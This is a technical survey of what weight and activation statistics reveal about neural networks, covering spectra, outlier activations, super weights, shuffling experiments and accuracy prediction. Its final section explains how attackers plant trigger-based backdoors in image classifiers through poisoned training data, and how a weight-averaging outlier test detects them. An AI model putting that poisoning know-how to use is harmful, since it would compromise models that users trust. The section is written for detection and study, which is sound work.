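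Such a mixture has heavy tails even if the data contain no interesting structure. Its excess kurtosis is 3 · Var(R)/E(R)², where R is the squared length and E(R) is its mean. A logistic distribution has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, which the mixture reaches when the standard deviation of R is about 63% of its mean. Tokens of unequal length could therefore account for much of the difference between Gaussian and logistic activations, although nobody in the exchange with Conjecture tested this.

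The theorem applies to GPT-2 only roughly. If one coordinate is huge at every token, all the activation vectors point partly the same way and are far from perpendicular. Conjecture also found that a few directions hold much of the variance of the residual stream. The theorem's conditions are more plausible without the mean and the outlying coordinates. The theorem also concerns random directions, so it covers neurons only if their axes resemble random directions, which the axes of the cube do not.

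Still, the theorem implies that a bell-shaped histogram is weak evidence that a layer has little structure. Dümbgen and Zerial similarly warn against concluding that data are jointly Gaussian because several projections look normal. Meckes adds that a projection can be Gaussian for a reason other than the one the theorem gives, and suggests looking for projections that are closer to Gaussian than the theorem predicts.

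### Singular values and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The theorem about projections doesn't explain why the weights look Gaussian. The singular values of a weight matrix summarize it more informatively than a histogram of its entries. Multiplying by a matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection, and the singular values are the stretching factors. They depend on how the entries are arranged in the matrix, so they are not a marginal statistic.

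The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. If an m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m). GPT-2-medium's MLP input matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, so if their entries were independent, their singular values would run from about 32s to 96s, with the largest only about three times the smallest.

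Conjecture instead found that the singular values of GPT-2-medium's matrices, ranked from largest to smallest, followed a power law over most of the range and then dropped off sharply. The pattern was nearly the same in every block.

Conjecture took the power-law spectrum as a sign that the weights were less Gaussian than their histogram suggested. The tails later confirmed this, but the spectrum is poor evidence for it. The Marchenko–Pastur law requires entries to be independent with finite variance, but not Gaussian, so a matrix of independent logistic entries would have almost the same singular values. A power law therefore indicates that the entries are not independent draws from a single distribution, which a histogram cannot show.

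The histogram fixes the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries. How that total is divided among the singular values depends on how the entries are arranged. Sorting the 4.2 million entries of a Gaussian matrix by size and refilling the matrix row by row would make each row almost constant, and a single singular value of about 2,048s would account for nearly the whole total. The original random matrix has the same histogram, but its largest singular value is about 96s. Conjecture's *Addendum* compares trained spectra with those of random matrices drawn from fitted Gaussian and logistic distributions. This null model removes the arrangement and keeps the histogram approximately, whereas shuffling the trained entries would keep it exactly.

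The power law may come from the training text. Conjecture computed the covariance between tokens over 100,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and also found a very clear power law. But the attention output matrices in Pythia kept a nearly random spectrum throughout training, so the text does not produce a power law in every matrix.

Singular values also omit the directions in which a matrix stretches its input, which one would need to find a feature. Conjecture tracked these directions in Pythia by listing the 20 tokens most strongly associated with each of a matrix's top 30 directions. Early in training, the lists made no sense to the researchers. The number of matches with the finished model stayed low for most of the run and rose steeply towards the end. By contrast, the MLP spectra had their power-law form by the first checkpoint, and the MLP histograms had settled by step 20,000. Conjecture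 cautions that singular directions may be an unreliable guide to what a model represents. Even so, the matrices were evidently still changing long after the spectra and histograms had settled.

### Rotating the residual stream

For the residual stream there is an exact argument that marginals and function can come apart. Let h be the residual stream at one token. Each layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix W_read, and adds its output through another matrix, W_write. Choose any rotation R, replace every W_read with W_read·Rᵀ, and replace every W_write with R·W_write. The stream then holds Rh instead of h, but each layer still receives

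W_read·Rᵀ·R·h = W_read·h,

because RᵀR is the identity. The network computes exactly the same function, with the same features along rotated directions, although the histogram of nearly every coordinate has changed.

Normalisation is a small complication. Dividing a vector by its length gives the same result whether it happens before or after a rotation, but standard LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and scales each one separately. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models at the AI company Anthropic without these two steps, and the models performed just as well. The researchers then applied a random rotation to a trained model. Its test loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

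Since any rotation would serve equally well, one might expect separate training runs to use unrelated coordinate systems. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others, doing worse than a constant guess in most layers. After McCann fitted a single rotation between two models, using one batch of activations, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Rotation doesn't explain all of the difference between models, since the autoencoder's latents still fired on rather different inputs in the two models (the average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44), and the models studied are very small. But for most of the residual stream, the result supports treating the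 histogram of a given coordinate as an accident of the training run.

### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

The survey found huge values concentrated in a few coordinates. These outliers should not exist if the coordinates are arbitrary, because a strong feature along a random direction spreads over all d coordinates, and each receives only about 1/√d of its size. The network must therefore have a privileged basis, meaning that something makes its coordinate axes special.

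Elhage and colleagues based a test on this reasoning. They treated the coordinates of each token's activation vector as a sample, computed the sample's kurtosis, and averaged over many tokens. If the features lie along random directions, the coordinates behave like draws from a Gaussian and the kurtosis is 3. (Here and below, kurtosis means excess kurtosis plus 3.) In the table of activations, the test uses the histogram of a row instead of a column. It is particularly good at detecting outliers in fixed coordinates, which would remain if each column were shuffled separately.

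Kurtosis is very sensitive to a single outlier. A vector with 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest drawn from a standard Gaussian, has a kurtosis of about 840. After a random rotation, the value of 100 contributes about 3 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) analyses the same one-outlier model and shows that its kurtosis grows in proportion to the width of the network. Kurtosis figures from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare.

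Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of activations in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found it far above 3. Rotating the activations brought it almost exactly to 3, as predicted. They note that a high value implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because it could also arise if the features had Gaussian activations.

They then looked for the cause. The outliers remained when they removed the steps in LayerNorm that depend on the axes. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The model learned equally well, and the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the same vectors had heavy tails in the coordinates that the layers used. Models given a different rotation at every read and write also trained normally, and had only slightly heavy tails anywhere. This counted against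 the idea that rounding errors in computer arithmetic make certain axes useful. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates each step. Adam rescales each weight's step using running averages kept separately for that weight, so its path depends on the coordinate system. Kaul and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step, and about 3 with SGD.

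The model trained with SGD was also the worst at predicting text, but other experiments make it unlikely that it lacked outliers because it had learned less. In a language model with 12 million parameters, trained until both optimisers reached the same loss, excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found more extreme outliers with Adam in a small image classifier that learned equally fast with either optimiser. Normalisation layers increased the kurtosis for both optimisers, so Adam is not the only influence.

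Kaul and colleagues also built a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam processes them. OrthoAdam and a change to the attention layer together reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse at predicting text.

A kurtosis of 3 shows only that no coordinate stands out. The activations could still be large along some other direction, as they were in the model that Elhage and colleagues trained with a rotated residual stream. The optimiser experiments therefore explain why the outliers line up with coordinates, but not why the network produces such large values.

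### Massive activations and super weights

Research on that second matter has concentrated on massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than is typical that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Most studies use newer models than GPT-2, such as Meta's Llama. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they persist because later layers only add to the stream. Late blocks then cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Conjecture had already observed that the largest activation in Pythia rose over the first few blocks, stayed level, and fell at the end, so in this case a marginal statistic, the maximum at each block, pointed to a real mechanism.

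The MLPs in Llama multiply pairs of linear readings of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. In the blocks responsible, Sun and colleagues found that the affected coordinates are approximately

λ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that these coordinates nearly share, and λ is a large constant specific to each coordinate. A token aligned with s therefore sets off all of them together, in nearly fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the values to a single layer, in models of several families and sizes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger down further, to one input coordinate of that layer's MLP.

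The first token of a text almost always sets off the mechanism. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every text the attention layers apply the same linear map to it, which moves it towards the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary token at the start of a text in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, whatever their meaning, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations.

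Some of these values depend on a single weight. Researchers at Apple found that removing one weight from Llama-7B, out of nearly seven billion, left the model unable to produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including some larger ones, did little damage. They called the weight a "super weight" and found one to six in each of several other models. The super weight produces a massive activation that persists through the network. Without it, the model assigns much more probability to common function words and less to content words.

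A histogram of the weights would not show which weight this is, because other, larger weights matter far less. Apple's researchers found it using activation statistics for individual coordinates. They ran the model once on some text and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the MLPs' final matrices. The position of the largest output gives the weight's row, and the position of the largest input gives its column.

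### Optimiser artefacts or functional components

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a purpose. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models, varying one part of the design at a time. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 10.4 | 12,275 |
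| Extra normalisation after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 |

Models without massive activations did at least as well as the standard one, and the model with the largest massive activations did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that the standard placement of normalisation encourages these activations and that good language modelling doesn't require them.

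In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) also regard outliers as artefacts, which they attribute to long training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They compared three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in the more extensively trained ones. They traced the outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. In two of the three SigLIP2 layers they examined, the top three singular components supplied at least 95% of the largest activation's magnitude, compared with 14% and 19% in the same layers of CLIP. The three models differ in more than training time, so the comparison alone doesn't show that longer training caused the larger outliers.

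Removing these values from a finished model, however, can damage it. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations in a small GPT model to zero, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 26%. Zeroing four random activations had no effect. They argue that massive activations make networks robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Under such attacks, the share of the GPT model's predictions that stayed the same fell from 59% to 2% after the zeroing. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and an input x lies at a distance of |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from that boundary. A very large coordinate in x can increase this distance for many neurons at once, so a small change to the input switches fewer of them.

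Those results show that the trained network depends on the values, but not that it needed to develop them. Zeroing a number that has been nearly constant throughout training would disrupt a network even if the number had arisen by accident.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, offers more direct evidence of a function. Vemula trained language models with a separate channel for the final answer, which should make massive activations unnecessary if they arise because the residual stream must hold both scratch work and the answer. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel. In the 290-million-parameter model, the coordinate with the largest average activation was 7 times the median, down from 28 times in a standard model. But it was more concentrated on the first token, where its value was 3.4 times its average over all tokens, compared with 1.0 times in the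 standard model. Penalising the use of the answer channel increased this ratio to 4.7. Vemula trained each design only once, and the largest model is more than 20 times smaller than those of Sun and colleagues.

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the size of the outliers from their role. Their alignment with individual coordinates comes largely from Adam, and their extreme size depends heavily on normalisation. Both can disappear without hurting performance. A stable signal at the first token seems more useful to the network. In several models where Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations, attention still concentrated on the first token by other means, although input-dependent gates nearly eliminated this concentration too.

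On either view, the outliers reveal very little about which concepts a model represents. Fahradyan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who replaced massive activations with their average over many inputs and found almost no change in performance. This suggests that the exact values carry hardly any information about the particular text. At the affected tokens, the outliers can even hide other information. The next layer's normalisation divides the vector by its length, which the outliers dominate, so different tokens reach that layer as nearly the same vector.

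Outliers can also distort summaries computed from whole vectors. Suppose two tokens have unrelated content, but both have a value of 100 in the same coordinate and standard Gaussian values in the other 1,023. The cosine similarity of their vectors is about 0.91, almost all of it due to the shared coordinate. Subtracting each coordinate's average first removes the shared value, and the similarity falls to about zero.

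## What survives when trained weights are shuffled or resampled

Histograms and spectra describe a network's weights, but they don't show how much the network's performance depends on the properties they describe. An experiment can test this directly by keeping one statistic of the weights, randomising everything else, and measuring how well the network performs.

The pentagon shows how little a histogram of weights determines. Its weight matrix has two rows of five entries, which can be arranged in 907,200 distinct ways. Only 240 of these, or one in 3,780, give a regular pentagon. The others have the same histogram, but their feature directions have unequal lengths or uneven spacing.

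### Shuffling weights early in training

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) asked in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* whether the distribution of the weights explains what a network gains at the start of training. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with 272,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A full training run takes about 64,000 updates and reaches 91.5% accuracy. They shuffled the weights from update 500 or 2,000 and then resumed training from the shuffled weights.

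The experiments used pruned networks because a bad starting point harms them more visibly. To produce a pruned network, the researchers fully trained the original network, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, returned the rest to their values at update 500 or 2,000, and repeated these steps. With 17% of its weights left, a network that starts from update 500 can still match the full network after training. At that level of pruning, the changes made in the first 500 updates are essential. The shuffles tested whether successful training depends on the exact weights from that point or only on their distribution.

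Networks whose weights were shuffled, either across the whole network or within each layer, ended up no better than those that started from the original random weights. The weights had grown by update 500, so the shuffled layers still had a different histogram from the initial one, but the new histogram alone gave no measurable advantage.

When Frankle and colleagues shuffled weights only among those of the same sign within a layer, which kept the signs in place, the networks did slightly better at update 500 and substantially better at update 2,000. But combining the signs from update 500 with the initial magnitudes gave no benefit, while combining the magnitudes from update 500 with the initial signs kept part of the benefit.

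These results are hard to interpret because a shuffle is a large change to the weights. On average, it moves them as far as replacing each one with an independent draw from the same histogram, so the change has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the weights. Across all the perturbations, including plain Gaussian noise, larger changes went with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.67 at update 500 and −0.73 at update 2,000). Shuffling within individual convolutional filters did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights less. The experiments that mixed signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern worst, because their changes were similar in size but led to very different accuracies. The size of a change therefore explains much of the damage, but not all of it.

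The experiment tests how useful an early state is as a starting point. All the shuffled networks went through the rest of training, so they could recover. The experiment doesn't measure how a shuffle changes the function a finished network computes, since a finished network gets no further training.

### Redrawing weights from their covariances

A richer statistic records how a neuron's incoming weights vary together. These weights form one row of the layer's matrix W. If we treat the rows of a layer with d neurons as d samples, their covariance matrix, without subtracting the mean, is

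C = WᵀW / d.

This is a covariance of weights, not of activations. In the pentagon, the activations have equal variance in every direction, but WᵀW contains the overlaps between feature directions. It therefore determines every length and angle in the pentagon, leaving out only its orientation relative to the neuron axes.

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network works when only these covariances remain. They drew new weights as G·C^(1/2), where C is the covariance and G is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian values. This replaces every neuron with a random one from the same distribution.

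Doing this separately in each layer would fail. The second layer's covariance refers to the neurons of the trained first layer, and those neurons no longer exist. Guth and colleagues therefore rebuilt the network one layer at a time:

1. Draw the first layer's weights and compute its activations on the training images.
2. Find the rotation A that brings these activations as close as possible to those of the trained network.
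3. Convert the next layer's covariance to the new coordinates, as AᵀCA, and draw that layer's weights from it.
4. Continue to the last layer, then rotate the weights of the final classifier in the same way.

The best rotation in step 2 has an exact solution, UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of a matrix. That matrix is the average, over the images, of each trained activation vector multiplied by the transpose of the new one.

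A rotation is enough because of the law of large numbers. The inner product of a layer's responses to two images is a sum over neurons. If the layer is wide and suitably normalised, this sum is nearly the same for any sample of neurons from the same distribution. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation (counting reflections as rotations). McCann's comparison of Pythia models relied on the same kind of alignment, but between two trained networks.

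Guth and colleagues applied the method to scattering networks, which are convolutional networks that use fixed spatial filters called wavelets and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. A trained network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Redrawing its weights replaced every neuron in the hidden layers and lowered accuracy to 85%. Retraining only the final classifier then raised accuracy to 89%, though that step uses the image labels again.

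### How much the covariances contribute

The cleanest control would redraw the same network with every covariance set to the identity matrix, which keeps the fixed wavelets but leaves no learned structure in the weights. Guth and colleagues cite a rougher comparison, with published methods that don't learn their features. Most of those based on layered convolutional kernels score below 83% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the learned covariances help. But one such method, equivalent to an infinitely wide convolutional network, reaches 90%, so a score of 85% or 89% doesn't prove that a network has learned features. The comparison also mixes different architectures.

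Theory gives a clearer reason to expect the covariances to matter, at least for fully connected networks. If such a network is very wide and all its covariances are the identity, adding layers does not enlarge the class of functions it can approximate. Convolutional networks still gain from depth in this case, which may be why fixed features do so well on images.

Evidence also comes from removing parts of the covariance. In a scattering network with three hidden layers and a width of 128, projecting a layer's weights onto the about 30 directions in which they vary most preserved the network's accuracy. Thirty random directions in a 128-dimensional space would hold on average only 23% of the weights' variance.

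Much of this structure comes from the images rather than their labels. The main directions of a layer's input activations, which can be computed without labels, closely approximate the main directions of its weights, especially in early layers. Frankle and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network without class labels to recognise how far an image had been rotated. This training eventually produced a starting point suitable for pruned networks, but it took 40 passes through the data, compared with 1.25 when using labels.

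### Width, architecture and individual neurons

The redrawn networks approach the trained ones as width increases and fall further behind as it decreases. Guth and colleagues proved that, under their model, the average squared error after aligning one layer of width d is at most a constant times d^(−η), with

η = (a − 1) / (2(2a − 1)),

where a describes how fast the variances of the activations fall off along successive principal directions. The guarantee is weak in practice. They measured values of a close to 1, where η is close to zero. If a were 1.1, doubling the width would lower the bound by only 3%. The measured errors nevertheless fell clearly with width.

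How well the method works also depends on the architecture. For scattering networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger and harder image collection, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths used in practice. They also expect it to fail for the spatial filters that ordinary convolutional networks learn, because those filters respond to particular orientations and frequencies, and a single Gaussian cannot produce that selectivity. A mixture of Gaussians might, but they did not test one.

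Where the model does work, training has a surprisingly simple effect on the weights. Guth and colleagues followed them from the first update to the last and found that

W(t) ≈ W(0)·C(t)^(1/2).

Training stretches the initial random weights along a few directions and otherwise barely changes the neurons' positions relative to each other. Dividing out the final covariance almost recovers the initial weights. So in these networks, most of the differences between neurons are left over from initialisation, and the stretching contains what the network has learned.

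### Shuffling as a null model for spectra

A shuffle can also serve as a null model for the spectrum of a weight matrix. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied spectral densities, which are histograms of the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for a matrix with N rows. These histograms show the eigenvalues of the covariance C, up to scale, but not its eigenvectors.

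They compared these eigenvalue histograms with the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. In LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s that they retrained, most of the 500 eigenvalues of one layer lay below an edge at about 3.5, as the law predicts, but a few outliers reached about 25. The larger networks had no clear edge. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the density of eigenvalues λ fell off roughly as λ^(−α), with α between 2.25 and 3.02 in the three layers they examined. Across many image and language models, α lay between 2 and 4 in more than 80% of the layers they fitted.

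Martin and Mahoney proposed that training builds up correlations of every size in the weights, and that these correlations restrain the network much as an explicit penalty on large weights would. They called this explanation heavy-tailed self-regularisation. When they reduced the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet, its spectra went from nearly random to heavy-tailed and its accuracy on new images rose.

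A heavy-tailed spectrum can come from the distribution of a matrix's entries or from their arrangement. Independent entries with a density that falls off as x^(−1−μ), for μ below 4, give a spectrum that falls off as λ^(−1−μ/2). But Martin and Mahoney stress that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed entries. If shuffling the entries removes the tail and restores the Marchenko–Pastur shape, the tail came from the arrangement. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) shows this for a well-trained layer.

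Guth and colleagues dispute the power-law reading of these spectra. When they ranked the eigenvalues by size, the largest fell off exponentially, both in scattering networks and in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They also did roughly the reverse of a shuffle by dividing out the learned covariances. In the sixth layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the share of eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range from more than 25% to 8%. In the second layer, only 2% were outside the range afterwards. They conclude that the departures from randomness come mainly from the covariances, not from a heavy-tailed random matrix.

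Both groups find that training makes the weights strongly correlated, so this objection is more about the form of the structure than about whether it exists. Guth and colleagues also caution that a good Marchenko–Pastur fit doesn't prove the remaining weights are Gaussian.

### Why some eigenvalues survive a shuffle

Some large eigenvalues remain after shuffling, usually because the matrix has an unusually large entry. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as big as its largest entry in absolute value, wherever that entry is.

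A single entry must be very large to produce a singular value that stands out from the random bulk. In an N × M matrix whose other entries have standard deviation s, the threshold is about s(NM)^(1/4), where Martin and Mahoney expect a single added component to separate from the bulk. For the MLP input matrices of GPT-2-medium, this is about 45s. An entry of 100s would produce a singular value of about 125s, compared with 96s at the edge of the bulk. Smaller matrices have a lower threshold, about 14s for a 200 × 200 matrix.

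A nonzero average weight has a similar effect. Shuffling preserves the average, which acts as a constant added to every entry and produces one singular value of √(NM) times that constant. In the GPT-2-medium matrices, an average of 0.022s would be enough to reach the threshold. The corresponding direction is spread evenly over all coordinates, so a surviving eigenvalue does not always come from individual large weights.

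*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a theoretical extension of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, lists these surviving eigenvalues, called correlation traps, among the signs of faulty learning. The name is misleading because a random shuffle removes every correlation that depends on the weights' positions. Apart from random variation, the shuffled spectrum depends only on the matrix's shape and the histogram of its entries, so the number of traps is a marginal statistic.

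### Correlation traps and overfitting

Even so, the number of traps can track a real change in what a network does. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) studied networks that grok, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later start to do well on new ones. When training continued far beyond that point, performance on new examples fell, although accuracy on the training examples stayed nearly perfect. Prakash and Martin call this last phase anti-grokking.

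One network trained for ten million updates to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 examples. It had no traps while it was memorising or when it was performing best. By the end, its first layer had 7.5 traps on average and its second had one, and accuracy on new digits had fallen to about 50%, still well above the 10% expected by chance. A penalty on large weights reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, average accuracy on new sums fell from 97% in the best phase to 68% in the last, while the average number of traps per matrix rose from zero to 4.9. A small GPT-2-style model showed the same pattern.

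Traps therefore distinguish two phases that look alike in training and test accuracy. Whether they cause the decline in test accuracy is less clear. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, test accuracy mostly fell further or barely changed. They call a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so the label includes traps that the network relies on.

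They also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models with public weights from OpenAI, and found large numbers in some layers. They treat this as a reason for further testing, not proof of overfitting. Extreme weights could also explain the traps. Language models can depend on a few such weights, like the super weights Apple researchers reported, and a sufficiently extreme weight will produce a trap whether or not the model has overfitted.

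The exponent α has been a less consistent signal. Martin and Hinrichs associate α = 2 with ideal learning and lower values with overfitting. In the digit network, the average α of the two hidden layers fell from 4.0 during memorisation to 2.9 at the best test accuracy and 1.1 at the end, which matches the order the theory predicts but not the ideal value of 2. In the modular-addition network, α rose as test accuracy declined, though Prakash and Martin note that reliable fits were hard to obtain there.

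### From histograms to full weights

The permutation and resampling experiments can be arranged by how much of the trained weights they keep.

| What the experiment keeps | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Each layer's histogram | No better than the initial weights, after further training |
| Each layer's histogram and the sign at each position | Slightly better at update 500, substantially better at update 2,000, after further training |
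| Covariances of incoming weights, with the classifier realigned | 85% accuracy |
| The same covariances, with a retrained classifier | 89% accuracy |
| All weights | 92% accuracy |

The first two rows come from pruned ResNet-20 networks early in training and the last three from wide, fully trained scattering networks, so results from the two groups can't be compared on one scale. The levels are also not strictly nested, because weights drawn from a covariance reproduce the trained histogram only approximately and would normally lose a single extreme entry like a super weight.

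Any square weight matrix can be written as W = O·(WᵀW)^(1/2), where O is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The covariance leaves out O, which determines which combinations of inputs the individual neurons respond to. For d neurons with d inputs each, the covariance accounts for d(d + 1)/2 of the d² numbers in W, slightly more than half, and O accounts for the other d(d − 1)/2. In a wide scattering network, the next layer can compensate for a random choice of O. On ImageNet, where the Gaussian model fails, Guth and colleagues point to earlier studies that found neurons specialised in recognisable things, which a covariance alone would not preserve.

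## Predicting accuracy and detecting backdoors from weight statistics

A histogram of a network's trained weights can predict very well how the network performs, even though it is not enough to rebuild the network. This requires training a predictor on a large set of similar networks whose performance is already known, so that it learns which weight statistics go with which results. The same approach can detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Marginal statistics have had their clearest successes on these two tasks.

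### Predicting accuracy from 56 numbers

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers of the same design. Each had three convolutional layers of 16 filters and a final layer that scores ten classes, with 4,970 weights in total. A quarter of the networks trained on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SVHN (house numbers). Each network used its own random combination of training settings, such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the share of training images used, so accuracy ranged from chance to the best this design could reach (56% on CIFAR-10).

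The researchers summarized each layer's weights by their mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles, and did the same for its biases. With four layers, this gave 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 numbers per network, all of them marginal statistics. The predictor used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For each task, the researchers trained it on 15,000 networks and tested it on the remaining 15,000 or so.

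They measured success by R², which is 1 minus the predictor's mean squared error divided by that of the best constant guess.

| Information the predictor receives | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 per-layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| The same 7 statistics for all weights pooled | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
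| Training settings | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy predictions from per-layer weight statistics had 1.6% of the squared error of a constant guess, compared with 8.6% for predictions from statistics pooled across layers. So most of the error with pooled statistics came from leaving out which layer the weights belonged to.

The 56 statistics also predicted accuracy better than the full list of weights, although they contain less information. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that this is because a predictor given raw weights would have to learn to sort them before using their quantiles, and because learning from 4,970 inputs generally takes more examples than learning from 56. The relation between the statistics and accuracy is far from simple, since a model close to linear regression reached an R² of only 0.727 on CIFAR-10 with the same 56 numbers.

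Weight statistics predict accuracy partly because they reflect whether a network learned anything. Many of the networks stayed near chance accuracy. All biases started at zero, and among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, the largest final-layer bias was below 0.1 in the group that stayed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Making this easy distinction raises a predictor's R² a lot, so a value of 0.98 does not mean that the predictor is equally good at separating good networks from slightly better ones.

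The predictor also depends on being applied only to networks produced by ordinary training, since shuffling the weights and the biases within each layer would almost certainly ruin a network without changing its predicted accuracy. Even the predictor that received every weight in its original position made little use of the order. When the researchers permuted the parameters within a convolutional layer, its predictions changed by less than 5 percentage points on average.

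### Transfer to other tasks and larger networks

Unterthiner and colleagues next applied each predictor to networks trained on a different task. They scored it with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs it ranked correctly by accuracy minus the share it ranked incorrectly. Random guessing scores about 0. Predictors scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on the task they had learned from. On other tasks, they scored between 0.60 (from SVHN to MNIST) and 0.80 (from MNIST to CIFAR-10), so they ordered roughly 80% to 90% of pairs correctly.

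The predicted accuracies themselves transferred less well. Most of the MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while none of the CIFAR-10 networks reached 60%, so a predictor trained on one task made systematic errors on the other.

A harder test used 216 much larger ResNets, the best of which reached 93% on the original colour version of CIFAR-10. Their layers don't correspond to those of the small networks, so the predictor used only the 14 statistics of the final layer. The τ between its predictions and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of ResNet, which means it ranked about 64%, 80% and 66% of pairs correctly. This is clearly better than chance but well below the original result.

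The predictions agreed slightly better with the ResNets' accuracy on their training images than with their accuracy on new ones. The small networks hardly overfitted, so their two accuracies were almost the same and the predictor could not learn the difference. It may therefore measure how well a network fits its training data more than how well it generalises. Other properties can also leave traces in the weights. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) found that spectral statistics correlate with how easily an attacker can tell which records a network was trained on.

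### A backdoor's trace in the final layer

An attacker typically plants a backdoor (also called a trojan) in an image classifier by adding training images that carry a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and giving them all the same wrong label, the target class. The trained network assigns images with the trigger to the target class but classifies ordinary images correctly, so testing it on ordinary images won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who downloads the network usually can't inspect its training data but can inspect its weights.

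Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, derived a test from the way the final layer learns. This layer has one row of weights, Wᵢ, for each class i, and it multiplies that row by the activations z of the layer before. In most image classifiers z comes from a ReLU, so none of its values is negative. Each training step changes the row by

ΔWᵢ = η · average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z,

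where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for examples labelled i and 0 for all others, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. The factor yᵢ − ŷᵢ is positive only for examples labelled i. An ordinary class's row therefore gains positive multiples of the activations of its own examples and loses multiples of everyone else's.

The target class also receives the poisoned images, which come from every class and still show most of their original content. Training on them adds positive multiples of activations typical of all the classes to the target class's row of weights. Because the activations are never negative, that row's average weight tends to rise above the averages of the other rows.

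To detect this, Fields and colleagues averaged the weights in each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

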